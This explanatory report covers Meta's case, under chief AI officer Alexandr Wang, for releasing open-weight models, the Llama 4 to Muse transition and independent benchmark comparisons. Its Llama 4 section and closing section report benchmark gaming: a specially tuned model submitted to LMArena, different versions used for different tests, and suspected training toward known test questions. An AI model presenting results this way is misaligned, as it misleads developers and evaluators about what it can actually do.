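# Alexandr Wang's case for Meta as an open counterweight to OpenAI and Anthropic

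## Open and closed AI models, and Meta's place among them

Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On April 6, 2026, the news site Axios reported that Meta would eventually release open versions of the first AI models from Wang's team. SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) relayed the report the same day. According to Axios, Wang saw Meta as a supplier of widely available American AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, turned to governments and large companies.

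As a counterweight, Meta would supply models that limit the power OpenAI and Anthropic have over who gets advanced AI and on what terms. A business that can run a good Meta model on its own machines is less vulnerable to another company raising prices or refusing to sell. How much less vulnerable depends on what Meta releases, and people in the industry use "open" for several different arrangements.

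### What weights are

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that the program takes in text, predicts what comes next, adds that to the text and repeats. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly as the model works through an enormous body of text. Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA, its first widely known language model, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It used more than 30 trillion for the Llama 4 models two years later, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

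Most of that effort goes into producing the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights and the program that runs them has a working model without repeating the training.

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for most purposes means its number of weights. Many recent models have both a total and an active count. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them, about 4%, for any one token, because Meta divided some of its layers into 128 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. Each token passes through one of those blocks and through another block that all tokens share. The computer must still keep all 400 billion parameters in memory, but the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes.

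Total and active parameter counts both matter to anyone who wants to run a model at home. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they have room for a little over one byte per weight, so the whole model just fits. At one byte per weight, generating each token requires reading 42 gigabytes of active weights, which takes one of these machines about a thirtieth of a second. That is fast enough to be useful, though two computers with that much memory are far from ordinary household equipment.

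### Using a model through an API, or downloading it

Most software that uses AI sends text to a model on someone else's servers and gets an answer back, usually for a fee per unit of text. It does this through an interface called an API and never handles the model's weights itself. A closed model is available only through an API or its owner's apps. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under whatever license comes with them.

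One practical difference is privacy. Text sent to an API goes to another company. Users who download a model's weights can run it on their own computers or on rented ones, and the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, pointed out in 2024 that they can do so without sharing any data with the model's developer. That matters to a hospital or a law firm. A local copy may also be the only workable option in places without a dependable internet connection.

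The holder of the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the examples of languages with little written material and specialized professional work, which the owner of a closed model might not think worth the trouble. It also mentions security teams, who can adapt a model to search for vulnerabilities and run it inside their own systems during an attack. The owner of an API can offer customized models too, but it decides which changes to allow.

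An API's owner can change or retire a model, forcing customers who built products around the old behavior to adjust, while a downloaded model stays the same. The developer can ask websites to take the weights down, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and those people can share them. The French company Mistral AI went further by releasing its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as the NTIA noted, has no central point of control.

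This permanence makes flaws harder to fix. The owner of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with open weights, where the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and where products built on the old version keep its faults.

Being able to download a model also lets users choose who runs it for them. Few organizations own the hardware to run a model with 816 billion parameters, so many users of open-weight models still go through an API, but that API need not belong to the model's maker. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, it named seven outside services that offered the model, including Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI. As long as the license lets hosts compete, a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another and keep the same model, which isn't possible when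 one company holds the only copy.

People pay for closed models partly for convenience, since an API customer buys no hardware and can start with a few cents' worth of text, but mostly for quality. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), which deals with how theoretical physicists should obtain AI, calls open models "obviously desirable" for academics, cheaper to run and better for keeping data private. Even so, it finds them less useful in practice for general work in theoretical physics, and warns that physicists whose institutions allowed only open models would be at a disadvantage. It puts the lag behind the best closed models at six months to a year. That figure is a rule of thumb from one field, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also put the gap on prominent tests at less than a year, and said it had narrowed since January 2025.

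Closed models also differ in how much access they allow. When Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered API access only as a "private preview" for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) judged more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. In October, Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and offered it through its API from the first day. A still stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, was available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

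### Open weights and open source

"Open source" is an older term from software, where it means that anyone can read, change and redistribute a program's code. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, published one for AI in autumn 2024. Under the AI definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

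Weights alone fall well short of that. They let a developer modify a trained model, but they do not show how its maker trained it. The file holds billions of numbers and no readable rules, so opening it reveals little. When volunteers checked existing models against the draft definition, OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed, but Meta's Llama 2 did not. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Llama 2 among models that lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both, but cautions that these checks were part of drafting the definition and are not certifications.

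Other critics think the definition is too lenient. It requires developers to describe their training data fully and share what the law allows, but these critics think open source should require publishing all of it. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields like medicine, where privacy law prevents sharing.

Meta has never used these terms consistently. Its Llama 4 announcement called the models "open-weight" and, further down, described their release as part of Meta's "commitment to open source". Much of the press does the same, including the April 2026 reports about Wang's plans. When Meta's executives say "open source", "open-weight" is nearly always the accurate term.

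### The companies and Alexandr Wang

OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and generally do not release the weights. Google does the same (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). OpenAI made a partial exception in August 2025, when it released two smaller models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

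Meta's apps have 3.6 billion users, and it makes its money from advertising. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this as a structural advantage because Meta, like Google, can fund models with advertising revenue, while other laboratories depend on subscriptions and API revenue. A company in Meta's position therefore gives up less when it lets people download a model for free.

Meta's reputation for openness comes from Llama, the family of models that began with LLaMA in February 2023. Meta licensed that first model for noncommercial research and approved applicants case by case, so it does not count as open-weight in the sense used above. Later versions were much easier to get. Outside developers built on them, which gave Meta influence over the field, although in Nolan's account its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

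Muse, the model family that replaced Llama, began with a closed model, Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that it was also Meta's first AI model without open weights. Since August 2026 Meta has released both open and closed models, a practice called hybrid release. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, which it trained on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, a method called distillation. It then released an open-weight version of Muse Spark but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026) describes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta also has a personal assistant app called Muse that carries out tasks for its users, so a headline about "Muse" may refer to either the app or the models.

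The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also release capable open-weight models. In August 2025, one of Alibaba's Qwen models ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used comparison of chatbots. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), advanced and cheaper Chinese models have pushed American companies to lower their prices. Chinese companies, rather than Meta, already seem to be providing some of the counterweight, which helps explain why Meta's case puts so much stress on the word "American".

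Wang, 29, left MIT without a degree and cofounded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. He joined Meta in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. *Life After Llama* places that deal at the start of an expensive hiring campaign. Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the organization that builds the Muse models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, recruited him personally. Zuckerberg has also made much of the public argument for open models, including in a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, so a position that reporters attribute to Meta may be Zuckerberg's, Wang's or both.

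### Main events, April 2025 to October 2026

- **April 5, 2025:** Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick with open weights.
- **June 2025:** Meta buys 49% of Scale AI, and Wang becomes its chief AI officer.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with open weights.
- **December 2025:** Bloomberg reports that Meta plans to make its future language models closed.
- **April 6, 2026:** Axios reports that Meta will eventually release open versions of its new models.
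- **April 8, 2026:** Meta introduces Muse Spark as a closed model.
- **July 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1.
- **August 10, 2026:** Meta releases Muse Glimmer with open weights and promises to open Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg publishes his essay.
- **September 8, 2026:** Meta launches the Muse app in the United States.
- **October 12, 2026:** Meta introduces Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed.
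- **October 15, 2026:** Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.

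## What was reported in April 2026, and whose claims they were

Axios' *Scoop*, the story that started the coverage, is a page of short bullet points with no quotations from Wang or anyone else at Meta. Axios attributed some claims to unnamed "sources", some to Meta and some to itself, and left a few unattributed. Outlets that retold the story often blurred these differences.

### The Axios story, claim by claim

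| Claim | Whose it is | How Axios supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta will eventually offer versions of its new models under an open-source license | Meta's plan | "Axios has learned" |
| Meta will first keep some parts proprietary and make sure the models add no new level of safety risk | Meta's plan | Unnamed sources |
| Meta can widen access to the latest AI and give developers an American option | Wang's view | No attribution |
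| Anthropic and OpenAI focus increasingly on governments and enterprises | Wang's view | No attribution of its own, though the next sentence cites sources |
| Meta's own effort focuses on consumers | Meta's position | Unnamed sources |
| Meta wants its models distributed as widely as possible around the world | Meta's position | No attribution |
| Some of the largest new models will stay closed | Wang's indication | Unnamed sources |
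| The new models may trail the next ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in places, but will have strengths that appeal to consumers | Meta's expectation | Unnamed sources |
| The first models should help Meta catch up, and later ones should lead the industry | Meta's position | "Meta has said" |
| Meta reaches more people than its rivals through its free apps | Meta's position | "Meta argues" |
| Meta is hedging: open enough to win over developers, closed where its biggest models give it an edge | Axios' own reading | A comment labeled "Our thought bubble" |
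| Other companies that champion openness are also holding back their strongest models | Axios' own reading | The example of Alibaba's closed Qwen models |

Axios gave no source for the view most important to the case, that Meta can widen access and give developers an American option. That view probably came from the people who supplied the rest of the story. Readers can't tell whether Wang talked this way to colleagues or someone at Meta was describing his views for the press.

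Axios described Wang's aim as "democratizing access", which could mean giving developers weights they can run without Meta, or giving the public a free assistant in WhatsApp that Meta still controls. The open license in the story concerns developers. The argument about reaching more people than rivals concerns free apps, and it would hold even if Meta never released another set of weights.

Axios told readers not to expect a full return to Meta's earlier openness, and it gave no release date, license terms or indication of how good the open versions would be.

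### What other outlets added

The word "counterweight" comes from The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models*, a short summary that credited the idea to Wang, citing Axios. The Axios text does not use the word. It described a difference in customers, with OpenAI and Anthropic selling to institutions and Meta going after consumers. Companies can serve different customers without limiting each other's power, so "counterweight" is a stronger claim than what Axios described.

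It was still a fair guess, since someone who wants an open American option presumably thinks the closed ones are not enough. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued explicitly in an August essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) interpreted this as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay is good evidence of Zuckerberg's views in August, but weaker evidence of Wang's in April.

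The Decoder also dropped two hedges. It reported that Meta's largest models would stay closed, when the original claim was that "some" of them would, and that the new models won't compete across the board, when the original claim was that they "may not."

Gizmodo's *As Meta Flounders, It Reportedly Plans to Open Source Its New AI* put Meta's planned AI spending at more than $600 billion, a figure that was not in the Axios story. Gizmodo also guessed that Meta would offer licensing agreements to companies that wanted to use the models. Its example was Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, which had recently revealed that it based its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Gizmodo expected more companies to do the same because training a model from scratch costs so much, and it thought Meta would be the biggest frontier developer offering them a model to start from. This is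 a reasonable business argument, but nobody at Meta had made it, and it does not quite fit the reported focus on consumers, because the customers would be other companies.

*Meta*, an article on the German technology site Heise, differed most from the original Axios report. It said Axios had reported that Meta would open a significant portion of the models' source code, and suggested that some of the models could therefore go beyond open weights. Axios had not mentioned source code. Heise and Gizmodo also both gave safety or security as Meta's reason for keeping parts proprietary, although Axios had listed the proprietary parts and the safety check as separate conditions. The difference matters because a company may want to withhold a harmless component that rivals would find useful.

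### What Wang said on the record

Wang gave few interviews in his first year at Meta. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast episode from May 13, is billed as the first time he had spoken about the new model and describes him as having "basically been in hiding" since he left Scale AI. His on-the-record statements in the week of the Axios story were posts on X on April 8, the day Muse Spark launched.

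VentureBeat's *Goodbye Llama Meta launches new proprietary AI model Muse Spark* quoted several of Wang's posts. He called Muse Spark the most powerful model Meta had released and wrote that the company had rebuilt its AI systems from scratch over nine months. He added that bigger models were in development, "with plans to open-source future versions", and admitted to "rough edges". None of the posts that VentureBeat and The Decoder quoted mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, governments or the need for an American option. Wang therefore confirmed in his own name that Meta intended to open later models, but the reasons Axios gave for it still come from unnamed sources.

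A speech Wang gave in India on February 19, seven weeks earlier, gives those reasons some support. According to the transcript, *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that three and a half billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, and he described a "personal superintelligence" that would serve people whoever and wherever they were. He also said that Meta had recently opened a set of speech-recognition models covering more than 1,600 languages, and that its first new models would be good and later ones would push the frontier before the end of the year. The emphasis on ordinary users and worldwide reach matches what Axios reported in April, though most of that reach comes from apps that Meta controls.

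### April 8: Muse Spark arrives closed

Two days after the Axios story, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Anyone could use it for free in the Meta AI app and on the Meta AI website, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger within weeks. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy and reported that the company's shares rose 6%.

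People at Meta and the reporters covering it described the prospect of an open version in noticeably different terms that day:

- Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) repeated that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source license.
- Wang wrote of plans to open future versions.
- Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).
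- Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement on its corporate site, went no further than "we hope to open-source future versions of the model".

Meta also published a long technical post that day under the same title, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which did not mention an open release. It reported that the model fell within safe margins "given its deployment context". That context was Meta's own products and a private API preview, so the finding did not show whether the weights would be safe to release.

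Wang's wording turned out to be the most accurate, since in August Meta promised to open a later model, Muse Spark 1.2. But Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* pointed out that Wang had written of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2, which could differ from the model Meta ran in its own products.

The closed launch did not contradict the Axios story, which had reported a plan to open models "eventually". SiliconANGLE had already described Avocado, the code name for Muse Spark, as a proprietary model on April 6. Axios had also reported that some of the largest models would stay closed, which might have led developers to expect Meta to open the smaller ones straight away. But Meta kept Muse Spark closed while describing it as "small and fast by design", so size was not its only test for what to withhold.

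The warning about rivals also held up. A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art, though it competed with the leading models at some tasks, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding. That same week, Anthropic was limiting the first release of its new model, Mythos, to a handful of technology companies for cybersecurity defense work, citing how powerful the model was. This was an example of the situation Wang reportedly had in mind, in which a closed developer decides who may use the most advanced AI.

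### How people who follow open models reacted

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, thought much depended on the word "eventually" in the first report. In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, he argued that Meta was taking the same approach as Google and OpenAI, which sell their best models and later release smaller, weaker ones with open weights. That weakened the idea of Meta as the missing American option, because developers could already download Google's Gemma models and the open-weight models OpenAI had released in 2025. Siegler was just as doubtful that Meta's free apps gave it an advantage, pointing out that Meta had the same apps when it was promoting Llama and they had not made Llama a success.

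He had predicted in July 2025 that Meta would keep its newest models closed and selectively open older and smaller ones. By October 2026 he was mostly right, since Meta had opened Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed. But Muse Spark Open is hardly a small model, and Meta released it only about six months after the first Muse Spark. The short delay matters because the field moves fast, and an open model released much later would be worth much less.

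The experts cited by The New Stack, a publication for software developers, were more worried about the terms of release. They doubted that whatever Meta released would meet open-source standards, citing the commercial restrictions in its "openish" Llama license. They also warned that undisclosed training details create risks for organizations accountable for the systems they use.

Developers who had built on Llama needed to know whether Meta would continue the model family. When VentureBeat asked, a spokesperson said only that the current Llama models would remain available. Some developers saw the closed launch as a necessary change after Llama 4, while others thought Meta was shutting them out now that it had a competitive model.

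Meta presented the closure as temporary, but The Next Web (2026) leaned towards the less charitable explanation that Meta did not want to give away whatever was new in its models' design during a close race. If this was Meta's reason, catching up would not remove it, because a company in the lead has even more to give away.

### The case in five premises

Nobody at Meta set the case out as an argument in April. Assembled from the reports and statements of that year, it has five premises:

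1. **OpenAI and Anthropic serve institutions first.** This is Wang's view as Axios reported it. Siegler partly agreed: consumers had been OpenAI's strength, but he saw the company turning towards enterprises to counter Anthropic.
2. **A broadly available American alternative would check their power.** The American alternative comes from the reported account of Wang's views. The claim about power comes from The Decoder's paraphrase and from Zuckerberg's essay in August.
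3. **Meta can build models good enough to matter.** Meta took this position with a caveat, expecting to trail in some areas at first and to lead later.
4. **Meta will release those models on usable terms, and safely.** Wang publicly stated the intention to open later models. The safety check comes from Axios' sources, and no one had specified the terms.
5. **The release brings Meta enough to justify its cost.** In April this was journalists' reasoning. Axios suggested that Meta would gain influence among developers, and Gizmodo suggested licensing deals.

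The case needs all five, and some of them conflict. The better Meta's models become, the more it gives up by releasing them. Meta gives up little by releasing a model that trails far behind, but such a model puts little pressure on anyone. To act as a counterweight, Meta has to release models that customers of OpenAI and Anthropic would seriously consider using instead, at a time when it could charge for those models itself.

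## From Llama 4 to Muse: whether Meta could build competitive models

The third premise of Wang's case is that Meta could build a model that customers of OpenAI or Anthropic would consider switching to. When Axios reported on his plans in April 2026, Meta had not released a new large language model for a year, and its last ones had embarrassed the company. Nobody outside Meta could tell whether it was still able to build a competitive one.

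### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models. It offered Maverick as a general-purpose assistant and the smaller Scout for work on very long documents. Scout can take in 10 million tokens at once, which was still the highest limit in November 2026 in the *Comparison of Models* table kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm.

The trouble began on LMArena, the site behind the Chatbot Arena ranking. Visitors type a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. But visitors had voted on an "experimental chat version" Meta had tuned for conversation, and developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version a few days later, it came 32nd.

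Meta had partly disclosed the substitution by mentioning the experimental version in its announcement. LMArena's operators still said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules.

At the same time, people online were making a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true". His denial covered only the training accusation, not the one about substitution, since a company can avoid training on test questions and still submit a specially prepared model for testing.

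Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, revived the substitution charge in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun is credible in that he worked at Meta throughout, but he did not run the Llama 4 team and had left to start his own company by the time he spoke. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) gives a consistent account, reporting that Meta later admitted boosting scores with unreleased versions fine-tuned for specific tasks, while the released model did worse.

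Although Meta had made Maverick look better than it was, the public version did well in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* ranked it second among all "non-reasoning" models, open or closed, close behind a model from DeepSeek. Non-reasoning models answer straight away, whereas reasoning models first work through the problem step by step. But non-reasoning models were going out of date. Reasoning models from American companies already had a decisive lead overall, and Meta had no reasoning model.

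### The model that never came out

Meta had announced a third Llama 4 model, Behemoth, alongside the other two. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training, but Meta said it already beat leading rivals on several science and mathematics tests.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. In July the New York Times reported that senior people in Wang's new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Both stories relied on unnamed sources. Meta told the Times that its position on open source was unchanged and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models.

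Meta released no model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), so the strongest open model Meta had promised never reached developers.

### How Zuckerberg rebuilt the team

Zuckerberg and Wang told the story of their partnership on an October 2026 podcast, which Witman summarized. Shortly after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice and messaged Wang on WhatsApp while Wang was in a staff meeting. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

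Zuckerberg recalled two principles from the memo: a small number of very good researchers matters more than a large staff, and Meta should be willing to start again from scratch. He said Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4. This account flatters the two people who gave it, and they gave it just after a successful launch, but what Meta did next matches the memo.

The $14.3 billion Scale AI deal followed in June 2025 and gave Meta its first chief AI officer. Kahn notes that Meta's shares carried no votes, so it had no say in running Scale AI. Wang and Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from rival laboratories with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including company shares.

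Most of those figures come from people with a reason to distort them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that month, called the bonus "fake news". Both statements can be true if Meta made such offers to a few people and spread the money over several years.

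Meta was still hiring long after the first wave. According to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), Metz joined Meta in August 2026 and was to report to Wang. He had left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026, an example of how quickly leading researchers were changing employers.

### Reorganizations, cuts and departures

Meta reorganized its AI staff several times while Wang's team was building its first model:

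- In August 2025 Wang split Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups, with a small one, TBD Lab, in charge of the largest models.
- In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organization and spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.
- In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence.
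- In March 2026 Meta set up a separate applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president who came from its virtual-reality division.

Saba's group was to work alongside Wang's and supply data for improving the models, but Saba reports to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Kahn reported that many observers took this to mean Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. The internal memo described the group only as an engine for making the models better.

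Accounts of personal friction are harder to weigh. In December 2025 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Bosworth and Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wanted Wang's team to use Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang reportedly wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Such a disagreement is plausible at a company that earns its money from advertising and was spending heavily on research, and it need not have been bitter.

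LeCun told the Financial Times on the record that Wang learned fast but had no experience of doing research or of what attracts researchers. A Wall Street Journal profile, carried in Hebrew as Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), credited Wang with bringing Meta back into the AI race but said he had stirred resentment among its employees. Zuckerberg said on the October podcast that he had quietly admired Wang for years. Meta lost LeCun, one of the best-known scientists in the field, in the course of its recovery, though these accounts don't settle whether Wang is easy to work with.

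### From Avocado to Muse Spark

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Avocado, the model later named Muse Spark, from that month to at least May because it did worse than rival models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Unnamed sources told the paper that Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not the newer Gemini 3.0, and that Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini. Meta replied that the model would be good and, more importantly, would show how fast the company was improving.

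Muse Spark came out on April 8, earlier than the reported new date. The description of its quality was more accurate than the reported date, because the published results put the model close behind the leaders.

Muse Spark beat rival models on some of Meta's own tests and trailed them on others. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Kahn lists scores between 92.7% and 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It came first on a hard set of health questions with 42.8%. Meta also said its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but if true, it would explain how a new team caught up so quickly.

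After Llama 4, an independent tester's results were better evidence than Meta's own. Artificial Analysis runs a set of tests itself and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Muse Spark scored 52, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which tied for the lead at 57. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and Scout 13, so Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release.

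But the jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates how much Meta had improved at training models. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and much of its gain over Maverick comes from working through problems before answering. Every other leading lab had already made that change.

### Six months on one index

Artificial Analysis replaced or reweighted tests in its index several times in 2026 as models became too capable for them. Meta's scores of 52 in April and 51 in July therefore do not mean that its models failed to improve. Its scores are comparable only with rivals' scores from the same date and the same version of the index.

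| 2026 | Index version | Meta's model | Meta | Best from Anthropic | Best from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 4 | Muse Spark | 52 | 53 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 57 (GPT-5.4) |
| July 10 | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| August 5 | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| September 2 | 4.1, regraded | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 61 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
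| October 12 | 4.3 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 53 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Late October | 5 | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Meta's April release looks worse on later versions of the index than it did at the time. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists the original Muse Spark at 43 and GPT-5.4 at 51, a gap of eight points, up from five. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, both scored 44, so two months after its launch Meta's closed model was no better than these Chinese models.

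Meta reached GPT-5.4's level in July with Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 before the first Muse Spark, so Meta was at least three months behind OpenAI, which had since released GPT-5.6. Meta was improving fast, but so were several other companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader that month, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), while Meta was nine points behind.

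The clearest weakness was agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task with many steps. In GDPval-AA, one part of the index, models produce presentations, analyses and other office work and are rated through head-to-head comparisons. Muse Spark scored 1427 in April, against 1676 for GPT-5.4. On a later version of the test, the first Muse Spark scored 1144 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 1631, ranking fifth among the models in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5 led with 1852.

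Muse Spark's gains on factual questions came from declining to answer more often when unsure. A test by Artificial Analysis rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and makes no deduction when a model declines. Between the first Muse Spark and version 1.2, the score rose from 4 to 22 even though the share of correct answers fell from 45% to 38%. The change makes the model more trustworthy but not more knowledgeable, and users may notice that it answers fewer questions.

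### September, when Meta caught up with OpenAI for a day

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released on September 2, was the first Muse model to match OpenAI's best. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported that Wang called it competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding and ahead of every Chinese model. Constantin cautioned that such comparisons are hard to check.

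The independent scores support part of this. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the model an index score of 61, equal to GPT-5.6 Sol and one point above GLM-5.3, a strong Chinese model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, so calling Muse Spark 1.3 "competitive" was generous. Muse Spark 1.3 was cheaper than its closest rivals, though. It cost an average of $0.55 per task in the index, against $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no model that scored 59 or higher cost less.

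Artificial Analysis also tested a stronger setting of the model, which scored 62 but was available only to Meta's partners. The firm reported the two settings separately and said which one the public could use, information that LMArena's visitors had lacked about Llama 4. Separate labels make it harder to substitute one version for another, which readers who remember Llama 4 might worry about because Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access to several Muse models.

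Meta's parity with OpenAI did not last. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the index in July, and by September 3 Artificial Analysis was publishing results for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Meta had still cut its lag behind OpenAI from at least three months to about two.

### Muse Wonder and a harder set of tests

When Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on October 12, it called them state of the art at personal and professional agentic tasks, and the first scores were the best Meta had achieved against its rivals. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, judged that only Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead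 on traditional benchmarks. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he asked whether Meta now belonged with OpenAI and Anthropic or in a second tier with Google and xAI.

Meta's models looked less competitive two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index on October 27 with new tests of coding and scientific work. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Muse Wonder Full could have scored no more than 50. The ordinary Muse Wonder, the version developers can use through Meta's API, scored 44, which was 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had yet to release.

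One possible reason for the drop is that Meta had been training with the older tests in mind, which people will suspect given what happened with Llama 4. Artificial Analysis had been moving towards test questions that companies cannot see. Its September update, version 4.2, gave such questions more weight "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and private or held-out material made up 60% of version 5.

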